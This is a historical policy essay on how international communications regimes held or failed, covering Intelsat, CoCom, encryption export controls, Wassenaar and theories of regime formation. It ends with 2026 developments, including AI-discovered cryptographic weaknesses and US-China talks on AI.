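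The United States had expected to lose influence as other countries caught up. By then it had secured what it most wanted, a geostationary system that reached developing countries. The promise of new terms also made it easier for Europe to accept American control in 1964, when refusing would have left it without a satellite system.

The Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, never became a serious rival to Intelsat. In 1968, O'Connell feared that a Soviet satellite over the Indian Ocean would win over countries such as India, Egypt and Cambodia. The Soviet Union and eight allies, including Cuba and Mongolia, founded Intersputnik in 1971 and gave each member one vote, which answered the Soviet complaint about American control of Intelsat. But the Soviet Union was behind in satellite technology, and most of its long-distance traffic was domestic, so it had less reason to invest in a global network.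 Countries that mainly wanted to call Western Europe and North America also gained more from Intelsat, because those regions were already connected to it.

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It lost some business to domestic satellites in the 1970s and more to regional organisations, such as Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab states' Arabsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s much of its telephone traffic moved to fibre-optic cables.

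Competition also undermined the arrangement that had helped poorer members. Intelsat had to charge the same prices in every country, so when it cut them to keep customers in rich countries, it had to cut them in developing countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Rich members saw less and less reason to support it, and after the Cold War the United States no longer needed satellites to compete with Moscow for the loyalty of developing countries.

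In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company. The State Department, which welcomed the change, counted 144 members at the time. A small intergovernmental body remained to protect service to countries that still depended on the satellites. Zeus Holdings, a company set up by private investors, bought Intelsat in January 2005. SpaceRef reports that in June 2006 American regulators approved Intelsat's merger with PanAmSat, a private competitor founded in the 1980s to break its monopoly.

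## Export controls on telecommunications and encryption, 1949 to 2026

The United States could enforce Memorandum 338 almost alone because hardly any other country had rockets. It could not control telephone exchanges, cable or computers that way, because its allies also made them and wanted to sell them to the Soviet bloc. So in 1949 it agreed with its main Western European allies to coordinate what they would refuse to sell. The body they created, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), began work in Paris in January 1950. By 1990, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, its members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

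### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no treaty. Its members kept three lists, which covered weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use industrial goods. The industrial list included most advanced telecommunications equipment. Every member had to agree before the committee added or removed an item.

A French company that wanted to sell a listed telephone exchange to Poland, for example, had to apply to the French government for a licence. If the government supported the sale, it put the case to the committee, where a single objection could stop it. Members could decide for themselves on less sensitive goods, which Tech Monitor thought left wide scope for bending the rules.

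Members enforced the lists through their own customs officers and courts, so the penalty for a breach depended on the exporter's country. A Reagan-era paper at the Reagan Library proposes uniform penalties and more on-site inspections.

CoCom members had an incentive to break their own controls, because a country that sold a listed machine kept all the profit but shared the military risk with its allies. Buyers also helped hide violations. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and the state-owned Kongsberg company of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The suppliers were still adjusting the software at the Soviet site in 1984. In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and a Kongsberg subsidiary for three years. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* calls this the only evasion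 case that drew a strong American response, although smugglers had also diverted semiconductor technology and powerful computers.

Neutral countries could undercut the controls too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described a case in which the Defense Department withdrew its objection to selling the Soviets bearing-making machinery. The department never asked whether the Swiss, who made similar machines, might also refuse to sell them.

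### A cable across Siberia

In late 1989 the Denver telephone company US West and British Telecom were promoting the Trans-Siberian Lightline, a fibre-optic cable across the Soviet Union that would have closed the main gap in a fibre route around the world. The Soviet telecommunications ministry was a partner, and Tech Monitor reported that West Germany's telecommunications minister was arguing for the project in Washington.

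On 6 June 1990 the US Commerce Department announced that it would refuse US West an export licence for a cable. According to the Heritage Foundation, CoCom governments opened a meeting in Paris that day at which they lifted many other restrictions on high technology, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to ease American controls. The United States had already approved $2.6 billion in export licences for the Soviet Union from 1987 to 1989, against about $1 billion in applications that officials did not approve (GAO, 1990).

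The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that defence officials apparently feared the Soviet armed forces would move their messages from microwave links to the fibre-optic cable. Part of a microwave beam carries on past the receiving tower, and a well-placed satellite or listening post can pick it up. Light in a buried fibre does not escape in this way, so an eavesdropper has to reach the cable itself. Tech Monitor reported that a rival undersea cable scheme might get permission because officials thought the cable would be easier to tap.

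CoCom's new, much shorter list of May 1991 still barred exports of the most advanced fibre systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*. In March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up, the United States dropped its general opposition to fibre exports. American intelligence agencies had until then argued that these exports would hamper their eavesdropping, according to a news report in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. In June, CoCom authorised fibre sales to the former Soviet republics, case by case (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

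Tech Monitor reported that these rules still blocked the Lightline because they restricted cables passing near military and nuclear sites. In *U.S. Pressed to Loosen Technology Export Rules*, a Los Angeles Times article published during the Clinton administration, a US West executive was still blaming export controls for the missing Siberian link. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, 45 months after the refusal. By then, an undersea fibre cable from Denmark had reached Russia.

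Refusing the cable achieved what officials wanted in the short term. Nobody could lay thousands of kilometres of cable in secret, and nearly all the companies able to supply it were in CoCom countries, so there was no easy way around the refusal. The delay kept Soviet and then Russian traffic on links that American agencies could intercept, through the coup attempt of August 1991 and the months when Washington most wanted to know who controlled the nuclear weapons. How much the agencies learned remains secret. The most sensitive military messages were probably already encrypted or sent over protected lines, so the useful intelligence may have come mainly from ordinary official calls. US West lost the project, and Russians waited longer for decent international telephone service.

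### Satellites for Chinese rockets

Commercial satellites posed a harder licensing problem because American manufacturers wanted to launch them on Chinese rockets. Schinasi (1998) told the Senate in *Export Controls* that the techniques for fitting a satellite to its rocket resemble those used for ballistic missiles. President Reagan decided in 1988 to allow such launches, and a January 1989 agreement let China launch nine American-built satellites through 1994. After the killings around Tiananmen Square that June, American sanctions blocked these launches unless the president waived the sanctions.

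Satellite exports then depended heavily on which department issued the licence. The State Department controlled munitions and could ignore commercial interests, while the Commerce Department had to weigh them. When Washington punished China over missile technology in 1993, it blocked exports of satellites licensed by State but allowed those licensed by Commerce. Manufacturers therefore preferred Commerce. In October 1995 State refused to give up control of the satellites it still licensed, Commerce appealed, and in March 1996 President Clinton transferred control of them all to Commerce.

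Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had refused a launch licence by September 1998, so the conditions attached to each licence mattered more than the decision to grant it. Companies had to follow a plan for protecting their technology, and Defense Department monitors attended launches and technical meetings. The controls were weakest when engineers talked to each other. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying the satellite Intelsat 708 crashed seconds after lift-off, and the manufacturer, Loral, took part in a review of the failure without the licence that the government said it needed. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the charges. By then Congress had returned satellite licensing to the State Department, and European companies began advertising satellites without American parts. Licensing of most commercial satellites went back to Commerce in 2014,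 but the ban on launching them from China remained.

### Encryption as a munition

During the Cold War, the United States classified encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Companies needed a State Department licence to export it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed their applications. This caused little trouble while the main customers were governments, but by the early 1990s software companies wanted to use encryption to protect email and online purchases.

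A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a string of ones and zeros. Anyone who knows the method can try every key, and each additional bit doubles the work. Export rules therefore limited key length. Under a 1992 deal, software with 40-bit keys received quick export approval. Netscape sold its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days with borrowed computers.

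Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. On average, a search finds the right key after testing half of the possible keys.

| Key length | Time to try every key on the 1998 machine | Treatment under the Wassenaar rules of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds | No licence |
| 56 bits | 9 days | No licence |
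| 64 bits | 6.5 years | No licence for mass-market products |
| 128 bits | About 10²⁰ years | Licence |

The Clinton administration tried to allow longer keys without losing access to encrypted messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls strongly while government agencies held a copy of each key, but few customers wanted it. At the end of 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption from the State Department to Commerce and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. American companies complained that foreign customers would buy elsewhere.

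Researchers challenged the controls more directly. Phil Zimmermann released an email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. The State Department ruled that Americans could export a textbook containing the source code of ciphers, but not a floppy disk with the same code. In 1997 Zimmermann's supporters used this distinction to export a later version of his program by printing it as books, shipping them to Europe and scanning the pages back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own cipher, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the licensing rules restrained speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

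### The Wassenaar compromise

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia but not China. With Russia as a member, it was unlikely to serve as an alliance against Moscow. Members still agreed on the control lists unanimously, but no member could veto another's sale. Each government decided on its own licences and reported some of them afterwards.

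The original Wassenaar lists exempted mass-market software, including strong encryption. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the other members to limit this exemption to keys of 64 bits. In return it accepted that products of up to 56 bits needed no licence and stopped seeking special treatment for products with key recovery. Software that anyone could freely obtain stayed exempt. The members dropped the 64-bit limit two years later.

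The American government relaxed its encryption controls in January 2000. Under the new rules, companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers after a single technical review. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. Exports to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained banned. Programmers could post encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. By then, more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the controls, the courts were turning against the controls, and European companies were selling products that American companies could not export.

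*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) argues that things without physical form are far harder to govern than equipment, and that effective regimes mostly focus on equipment. The fibre and encryption cases support this. Cable came from a few manufacturers, officials could see crews laying it, and a telephone company that bought some would need more, along with spare parts and engineers. Any competent programmer, by contrast, could write a working cipher from a journal article, anyone who downloaded one could copy it indefinitely, and officials could not see it being uploaded. American courts also gave published mathematics protection they would never have given a telephone exchange.

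### Did encryption controls achieve anything?

Critics of American export controls had strong evidence that foreigners, including spies and criminals, could get encryption without an American licence. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 167 of which used strong encryption.

Most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and the controls made that encryption weaker. Lotus sold an international version of its Notes email program with 64-bit keys but gave the NSA a way to read 24 of those bits, leaving the agency only 40 to search. European mobile telephone standards included a deliberately weak cipher for some export markets. In 2015, years after the rules were relaxed, researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to fall back on export-grade encryption,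 which they could then break with about $100 of rented computing.

The controls probably made bulk surveillance easier for the NSA for most of a decade. They also weakened security for ordinary users, including Americans, because some companies shipped one weak version of their products everywhere to avoid maintaining two. They did much less to expose the few people with the most to hide. People who argue that the controls achieved nothing usually consider whether strong encryption was available but not how many people used it.

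### A cipher designed in public

While it was still restricting encryption exports, the American government invited foreigners to design its next cipher. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for a replacement for its ageing 56-bit standard. In 1998 it accepted fifteen candidates, from countries including Belgium, Japan, Australia and Costa Rica. Their designers spent two years attacking one another's ciphers at open conferences. They found a flaw in the entry from Germany's Deutsche Telekom the day it was presented. In October 2000 NIST chose the design of two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published it the following year as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

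Choosing a common cipher is mostly a coordination problem. A bank in Singapore and a customer in Chile both gain from using the same method, and a government that also relies on the cipher would suffer from any hidden flaw in it. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for top secret American documents, which gave foreigners some reassurance. Even so, China developed its own national cipher, SM4.

Trust in the agency running such a process matters a great deal. In 2006 NIST also approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Researchers soon showed that its designer could have built in a way to predict its output. NIST withdrew it after documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so. AES held up better because outsiders had proposed it and hundreds of others had tried to break it.

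### Intrusion software

In December 2013, Wassenaar members added controls aimed at companies that sold governments tools for breaking into telephones and computers. Members feared that police in authoritarian states were using these tools against dissidents. The controls covered systems that create, deliver or control "intrusion software", as well as the technology for developing it.

Security researchers use much of the same knowledge as the makers of intrusion software. When the Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015 to implement the Wassenaar controls on that software, companies objected that an engineer might need a licence to report a flaw to a colleague abroad. The department withdrew the proposal. In 2017 Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks, and the American rules took effect in 2022.

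The controls had some effect on companies that wanted to remain respectable. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware firm Hacking Team in 2016, and German prosecutors pursued FinFisher for selling to Turkey without a licence. But Israel, which applies the Wassenaar lists in its own law without being a member, licensed its best-known spyware company, NSO Group, to sell to governments that used the product against journalists. The controls left each government free to approve a sale, and some wanted the diplomatic favours that sales could bring.

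### The weaknesses of December 2026

In the 1990s the NSA tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners. In 2026 it wanted everyone to upgrade their encryption, and it wanted to keep the methods of attack secret.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased AI models, and promptly told the US government. They withheld the methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

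The government had issued its warning three days earlier. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery through classified channels and called it new and valid.

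Anthropic had acted differently in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. The paper describes attacks that one of its models found on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a version of AES with some steps removed. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped designers without helping attackers. The December weaknesses, by contrast, are in systems that people rely on now.

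Keeping an attack secret protects some users of those systems much more than others. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for stored data. If information must stay secret for x years and its owner needs y years to upgrade, it is at risk when x + y is greater than z, the number of years until an attacker can break the old cipher. A hospital whose records must stay private for 20 years, and which needs three years to upgrade, is safe only if z is at least 23. Withholding an attack is unlikely to add that many years to z. Foreign agencies can copy the traffic today and wait until they can decrypt it, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information". Forging a digital signature on a login or a software update, however, is useful only while somebody still accepts the old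 signature, so keeping the attack secret until the upgrade is finished gives nearly complete protection.

Discoveries in cryptography have stayed secret for very different lengths of time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at Britain's signals intelligence agency, found the method now called RSA, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently in 1977. IBM's cipher designers discovered a powerful form of attack by 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish it until 1990. The December discoveries will probably stay secret for a shorter time than either, because two companies made them within months of each other and others are building similar models.

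The announcement also gave researchers more reason to look for the weakness by confirming that one existed. Some people had already guessed. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain the laboratories were holding back major cryptographic discoveries. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard. Their decision hints at where to look, though no official has confirmed it. The warning was still worth giving despite this risk, because few organisations will pay for an urgent upgrade without being told why.

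The NSA wanted the companies to pause their cryptographic work as well as keep it secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials about their progress since the summer. The companies had not broken current encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked for the pause partly because they feared China would steal the work, and it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) interprets the joint statement as a sign that the two companies are continuing.

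The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography strengthen it, and the history of AES supports that. The NSA's fear of theft is also reasonable, since stealing an attack would give an adversary access to it sooner than independent research might. Better laboratory security would reduce that risk without stopping the research, and both companies say they have tightened theirs.

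Withholding worked in December because very few people knew the methods and neither company needed to sell them. Netscape, by contrast, lost customers every year it obeyed the 40-bit limit. The companies could probably have published their attacks without breaking export rules, because the Wassenaar lists exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and American rules since 2000 have been lenient towards published cryptography. But the government had other means of pressure. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

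## Why some of these regimes held and others did not

The main arrangements since 1819 appear below in the order in which they began.

| Regime | What members had to do | Main powers | Military use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German press law, 1819–1848 | Censor shorter works and answer for them to other members | Austria and Prussia; not France | Governments approved their own propaganda | Smaller states complied, sometimes late; collapsed in the 1848 revolution |
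| Telegraph treaties, from 1865 | Connect lines, charge common rates, keep messages secret | Most of Europe; Britain from 1871; United States long outside | Governments could suspend service | Connection and common rates held; secrecy did not |
| Cable convention, 1884 | Punish ships that damaged cables | Britain, France, Germany, United States | War excluded | Easy to keep in peacetime; navies cut cables in 1898 and 1914 |
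| Radio treaties, from 1906 | Exchange messages whatever the equipment; avoid interference | All the naval powers, with gaps | Largely exempt | Basic rules survived the First World War and still apply |
| European wavelength plans, 1926–1939 | Keep to assigned frequencies | Most of Europe | Covered broadcasting only | Mostly followed until the war |
| Broadcasting convention, 1936 | Stop incitement and false news | Britain and France; not Germany, Italy, Japan or the United States | No clause on war | Little effect |
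| Radio rules applied to jamming, from 1947 | Leave foreign stations audible | Both superpowers | Exemption hardly arose | Moscow jammed on and off from 1948 to 1988 |
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Refuse listed goods to the Soviet bloc | Main Western allies and Japan | Denying it was the aim | Delayed some technology; some exporters cheated |
| Intelsat, 1964–2001 | Share one satellite system and its costs | United States, Western Europe, Japan; not the Soviet Union | Separate American system | Near-monopoly for over a decade, then competition |
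| Wassenaar encryption limit, 1998–2000 | License exports of strong mass-market products | 33 members, including Russia; not China | Members' own ciphers unaffected | Dropped after two years |
| Telecommunication regulations, 2012 | Cooperate, in general terms, on security and spam | China and Russia; not the United States | Still exempt under the ITU constitution | Two texts in force; calls unaffected |

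Governments mostly kept the rules on connecting networks and sharing frequencies, but they mostly broke those on secrecy and on what stations could broadcast, and they seldom agreed to any rules for wartime. The historians Tworek and Müller found much the same pattern in a collection of studies covering the post to satellites. They add that technical standards last because each country builds its equipment around them, which makes later changes expensive.

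However, Frank Beyersdorf, a contributor to the same collection, argues that calling a standard technical was itself a political act that hid a contest over markets. Not every rule on carriage succeeded. The telegraph union tried and failed to extend its authority to the prices of submarine cable companies, whose directors replied that cables were a natural monopoly and could survive only on high prices and few telegrams.

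### Krasner's case for power

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that disputes over global communications were about who would gain most from an agreement, and that relative power usually settled them. Plans A and B in the frequency game both lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements under which nobody can gain more without somebody else gaining less. Krasner thought that scholars who concentrated on mistrust and poor information had missed the main dispute, which was over which point on the frontier to choose.

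The frequency game shows how power could do this. Suppose North's transmitters are so strong that it still gains something when the two plans clash. If it gains less than 2, it prefers either plan to no agreement, and South has some chance of getting plan B. If it gains between 2 and 3, North prefers interference to plan B, so South can get only plan A or no agreement. At 3 or more, North does not need an agreement.

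Krasner argued that no regime formed for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites) because power was very uneven and governments disagreed about basic principles. The stronger states did what they liked. The United States began distributing satellite pictures of other countries in the 1970s. Many governments wanted a right to refuse this, but the principles the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986 did not give them one.

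Regimes formed for the radio spectrum and for telecommunications, where no state could settle matters alone. Krasner thought these institutions were useful, since everyone would have been worse off without them, and that they caused little conflict until new technologies changed who could do what, in the 1970s for spectrum and the 1980s for telecommunications. The 1997 American cap on telephone payments fits this account well.

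Power explains the 1930s less well. Britain, France, Germany and Italy all had strong stations, and none could silence the others. Differences in power cannot explain why they managed to share out wavelengths but failed to restrain propaganda, because the same governments held the same transmitters in both cases. During the Cold War, American stations broadcast to the Soviet Union without its consent, and the Soviet Union jammed them, so the strong did not simply get their way there either.

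Krasner's argument also does not easily explain the outcome in 1947, when American economic power was close to its peak. Beyersdorf recounts that the United States wanted a supranational agency to open the world's telecommunications markets, but European and Commonwealth governments suspected a bid for dominance and kept the existing arrangements at that year's conferences in Atlantic City. Krasner could fairly reply that the United States still needed other countries' networks to complete a call. But then wealth and armies are poor measures of power over communications, and a better one is how much a state can do without the consent of anyone at the other end.

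### Does Intelsat fit?

The United States had almost all the relevant technology in 1964 and still founded Intelsat with its allies. This does not contradict Krasner, whose cases of failure combined uneven power with disagreement over principles. Western governments broadly accepted a shared commercial system and argued about votes, contracts and management. The Soviet Union objected to the principle of basing control on telephone traffic and stayed out.

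American power was also narrower than the country's lead in rockets suggests. A satellite telephone call required a willing government at the other end, while a shortwave broadcast required only a listener with a receiver, and a satellite photograph required nobody on the ground. This difference probably explains more about which regimes held than the American lead does, because that lead was large in all three technologies.

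Krasner's account explains the terms of the deal better. The United States began with 61 percent of the votes, and its partners could do little more than delay it. Yet in 1971 it agreed to cap its vote at 40 percent, eight years before Europe's Ariane rocket ended its launch monopoly. American power had declined somewhat by 1971, because European firms had learned to build parts of satellites. Washington had also promised in 1964 to renegotiate, and it did so. *INTELSAT*, an article on the regime's transformation, instead attributes the loosening to governments discovering how much satellites could do, which meant that one global agency could no longer accommodate all their political interests.

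Washington also gave away more than a monopolist had to. According to Rein and Frank, in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, the American law of 1962 authorised a consortium that would serve all nations without discrimination, and membership later reached 114. Krasner's argument is useful here only if one measures power before the bargaining starts. Otherwise one could say that the United States got its way by sharing its system to win friends in the Cold War, and would also have got its way by refusing to share, so power would explain either outcome without predicting which would occur.

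### Shared gains from open networks

In *International regimes and global networks*, Zacher and Sutton (1995) argue that so many regimes serve all or most states that the wishes of the most powerful states alone cannot explain why regimes appear. Their book, *Governing Global Networks* (1995), compares shipping, air transport, telecommunications and the post. It attributes the rules in all four to market failures, in which each party's separate choices leave everyone worse off than necessary, and to conditions that threaten most states' control over their own affairs.

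International rules can be sorted into four areas, and the older communication treaties have some in each. Rules on jurisdiction include a state's right to stop a telegram. Rules on damage cover interference and broken cables. Rules on technical and procedural barriers required clerks in Paris and St Petersburg to use the same code, and rules on prices and market shares divided the customer's payment.

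Governments wanted commerce to flow, but also to keep control of their own policies. Blount, in *Authority and Regulation in an Interconnected World*, makes a similar point about telegraphs, where the rules left each state in charge where lines crossed its border. In their concluding chapter, *Normative continuities and international regime theory*, Zacher and Sutton argue that theorists of power politics have overlooked this kind of rule. A state that cares above all about its independence has good reason to support a regime that protects that independence. The censorship clauses of 1865 therefore helped make the treaty attractive to the tsar.

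This account explains the telegraph, telephone and radio treaties better than Krasner's. It also explains why the telephone settlement broke down. Once Britain and the United States had opened their markets, they came to value cheap calls more than protected monopolies.

Zacher and Sutton's argument from shared gains is much weaker on propaganda and jamming. States may race over a technology even when an agreement would benefit all of them, so showing that everyone would gain does not show that an agreement will hold. The four industries in their book also all had long-standing regimes, so Zacher and Sutton can compare strong rules with weak ones but cannot examine an industry in which governments tried to build a regime and failed.

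Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000), in *Integrating theories of international regimes*, think that interest-based and power-based theories can be combined, because each has considerable evidence but not enough to displace the other. They warn against trying one variable after another until something fits. For communications, it makes sense to use shared gains to explain why governments attend a conference and power to explain what they obtain there. They also describe the argument that regimes outlast their original causes because states have invested in them and would find them hard to rebuild. This helps to explain why nobody renegotiated the radio rules from scratch in 1919, although the difficulty of rebuilding them would not have stopped a government that badly wanted to break a rule.

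### Telling military uses from civilian ones

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask what makes a technology easy or hard to limit by agreement. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so they compare technologies on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it tends to grow as the technology gets cheaper.

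If a civilian factory looks like a weapons factory, inspectors must get close enough to tell them apart. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals other weapons, industrial secrets and targets for a future war. An agreement therefore needs enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that each side would rather have no agreement.

In the racing game, with a penalty of 2, restraint holds only if a cheat has at least an even chance of being caught. Suppose the inspections needed for this expose secrets worth 1 when the technology has a few isolated uses and 3 when it is used throughout the economy. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side without inspections. With them, it is worth 2 for the isolated technology, which is more than the 1 each side gets from racing. For the widespread technology it is worth 0, so both sides prefer to race. If satellites can detect half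 the cheating from outside, neither side needs inspections and both keep the full 3.

Vaynman and Volpe apply the argument to 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles from 1970: the superpowers agreed limits and could check them | Nuclear material: most states accepted intrusive inspections |
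| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits, and relied on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: states considered limits and agreed none |

Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can move between these groups. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without an inspection clause, because American officials thought they could recognise an armed satellite. By the late 1970s a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union asked the United States to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon. The United States refused but struggled to prove that it was not one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures needed to attempt verification might create "an unacceptable risk". Talks later in the decade also failed,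 even though the same two governments accepted detailed inspections of their missiles.

Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of their 29 cases as strong support for the theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. The ratings rest on their own judgement, and some are generous. They count motor vehicles as strong support because military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, the technology is widely used and no agreement limits it. But they don't record any government considering limits on motor vehicles, as they do for drones and cyber weapons. If no government wanted a treaty, its absence is poor evidence about why treaties fail.

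Vaynman and Volpe apply this reasoning to communication and cryptologic technology, which they leave out of their data. They argue that these are support functions rather than weapons, and that states would gain little from mutual restraint over them. They add that no international agreements have limited the excluded technologies. That is true of agreements between rivals to restrain themselves, but CoCom and Wassenaar both limited exports of telecommunications equipment and encryption, and Vaynman and Volpe count export controls on weapons as a form of arms control.

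Their argument still helps explain several of the communication cases. Checking the telegraph treaty's promise of secrecy would have required foreign inspectors to watch clerks handling state messages, which no government would have allowed. The 1906 radio treaty let navies hide equipment at public coast stations for a similar reason. The Brussels checking station avoided this problem because it could measure a radio signal's frequency without learning much that a government might want to hide.

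Hostile broadcasts were just as easy to detect, and listening to them exposed no secrets, so under Vaynman and Volpe's theory a rule on them should have faced few obstacles. The rule failed because there was no penalty for breaking it. The propaganda cases do not refute the theory, since Vaynman and Volpe say that technology is only one influence among many and do not claim that it determines the outcome.

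Where inspection is unworkable, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how a technology is used rather than who possesses it, and they recommend this for AI. Radio has been regulated this way since 1906. Treaties restricted a navy's interference with other people's reception, which those people could hear for themselves, but did not limit how many transmitters it could own. The drawback, Vaynman and Volpe say, is that nobody can respond until the harm has happened.

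### Rules that asked for little

Counting the regimes that held would overstate how often governments restrain themselves. Suppose states write 20 rules, of which 16 require almost nothing and 4 require a real sacrifice. If they keep all the easy rules and one of the hard ones, they have kept 85 percent overall, but the relevant rate for a government considering another hard rule is one in four.

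The record of these regimes is biased towards success because negotiators usually removed the hardest demands before anyone signed. Delegates left war out of the cable convention and most naval traffic out of the radio treaties. Those treaties did well partly because they barely restricted the conduct that mattered most to admirals. Some of the easy successes still involved real concessions. Britain promised in 1906 to oppose a rule requiring ships to exchange messages, but accepted it six years later, and European stations gave up wavelengths they were already using.

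Comparing clauses within a single treaty holds constant the membership, the balance of power and the general wish for an open network. In 1865 twenty states promised in one treaty to charge common rates and to keep telegrams secret. They kept the first promise but broke the second, which they could do without a neighbour noticing. Krasner's theory and Zacher and Sutton's cannot easily explain this difference, but the detection half of Vaynman and Volpe's can.

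The table also omits agreements that were never reached. Poland's tribunal for journalists, the American telecommunications agency of 1947 and the Soviet convention on satellite broadcasting were all proposed but never adopted. Vaynman and Volpe handle this better than most scholars by starting from a list of technologies instead of a list of treaties, and by searching for failed negotiations. Nobody seems to have done the same for communication technologies.

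Some of the table's eleven cases are also related. The telegraph union wrote the later telephone rules, the radio treaties copied its right to suspend service, and the telegraph and radio treaties merged in 1932. If this group of treaties succeeded because of some peculiarity, such as its early start in peacetime Europe, the table counts that one advantage several times.

The record is also biased against the regimes that look worst. Governments attempt demanding controls where the temptation to cheat is strong, so breaches are to be expected, and breaches attract more attention than sales that never took place. CoCom's reputation suffered badly when milling machines reached Soviet shipyards. Refused applications, such as the one for the Siberian cable, rarely made headlines, and nobody can count the exporters who never bothered to apply.

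## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, to December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. American officials also describe an understanding that people must stay involved in major military decisions. None of this is a treaty. Neither government has accepted a limit on the models it may build, and each restricts what the other can buy.

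### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in May 2024, in Geneva. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI while the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides held no second round of talks that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

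The promise required almost nothing new of the United States, which had made a similar declaration with Britain and France in 2022. It was newer for China, which American officials had been urging to make the same commitment. The promise covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader with minutes to choose depends on what the warning systems report, and the two presidents did not promise to keep AI out of those systems. According to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report published by TAG24, little further cooperation followed before 2026.

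### From Beijing to Washington

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit refers to a relationship of "strategic stability". A Chinese spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington issued no similar statement at first. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told a television interviewer that the two sides would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

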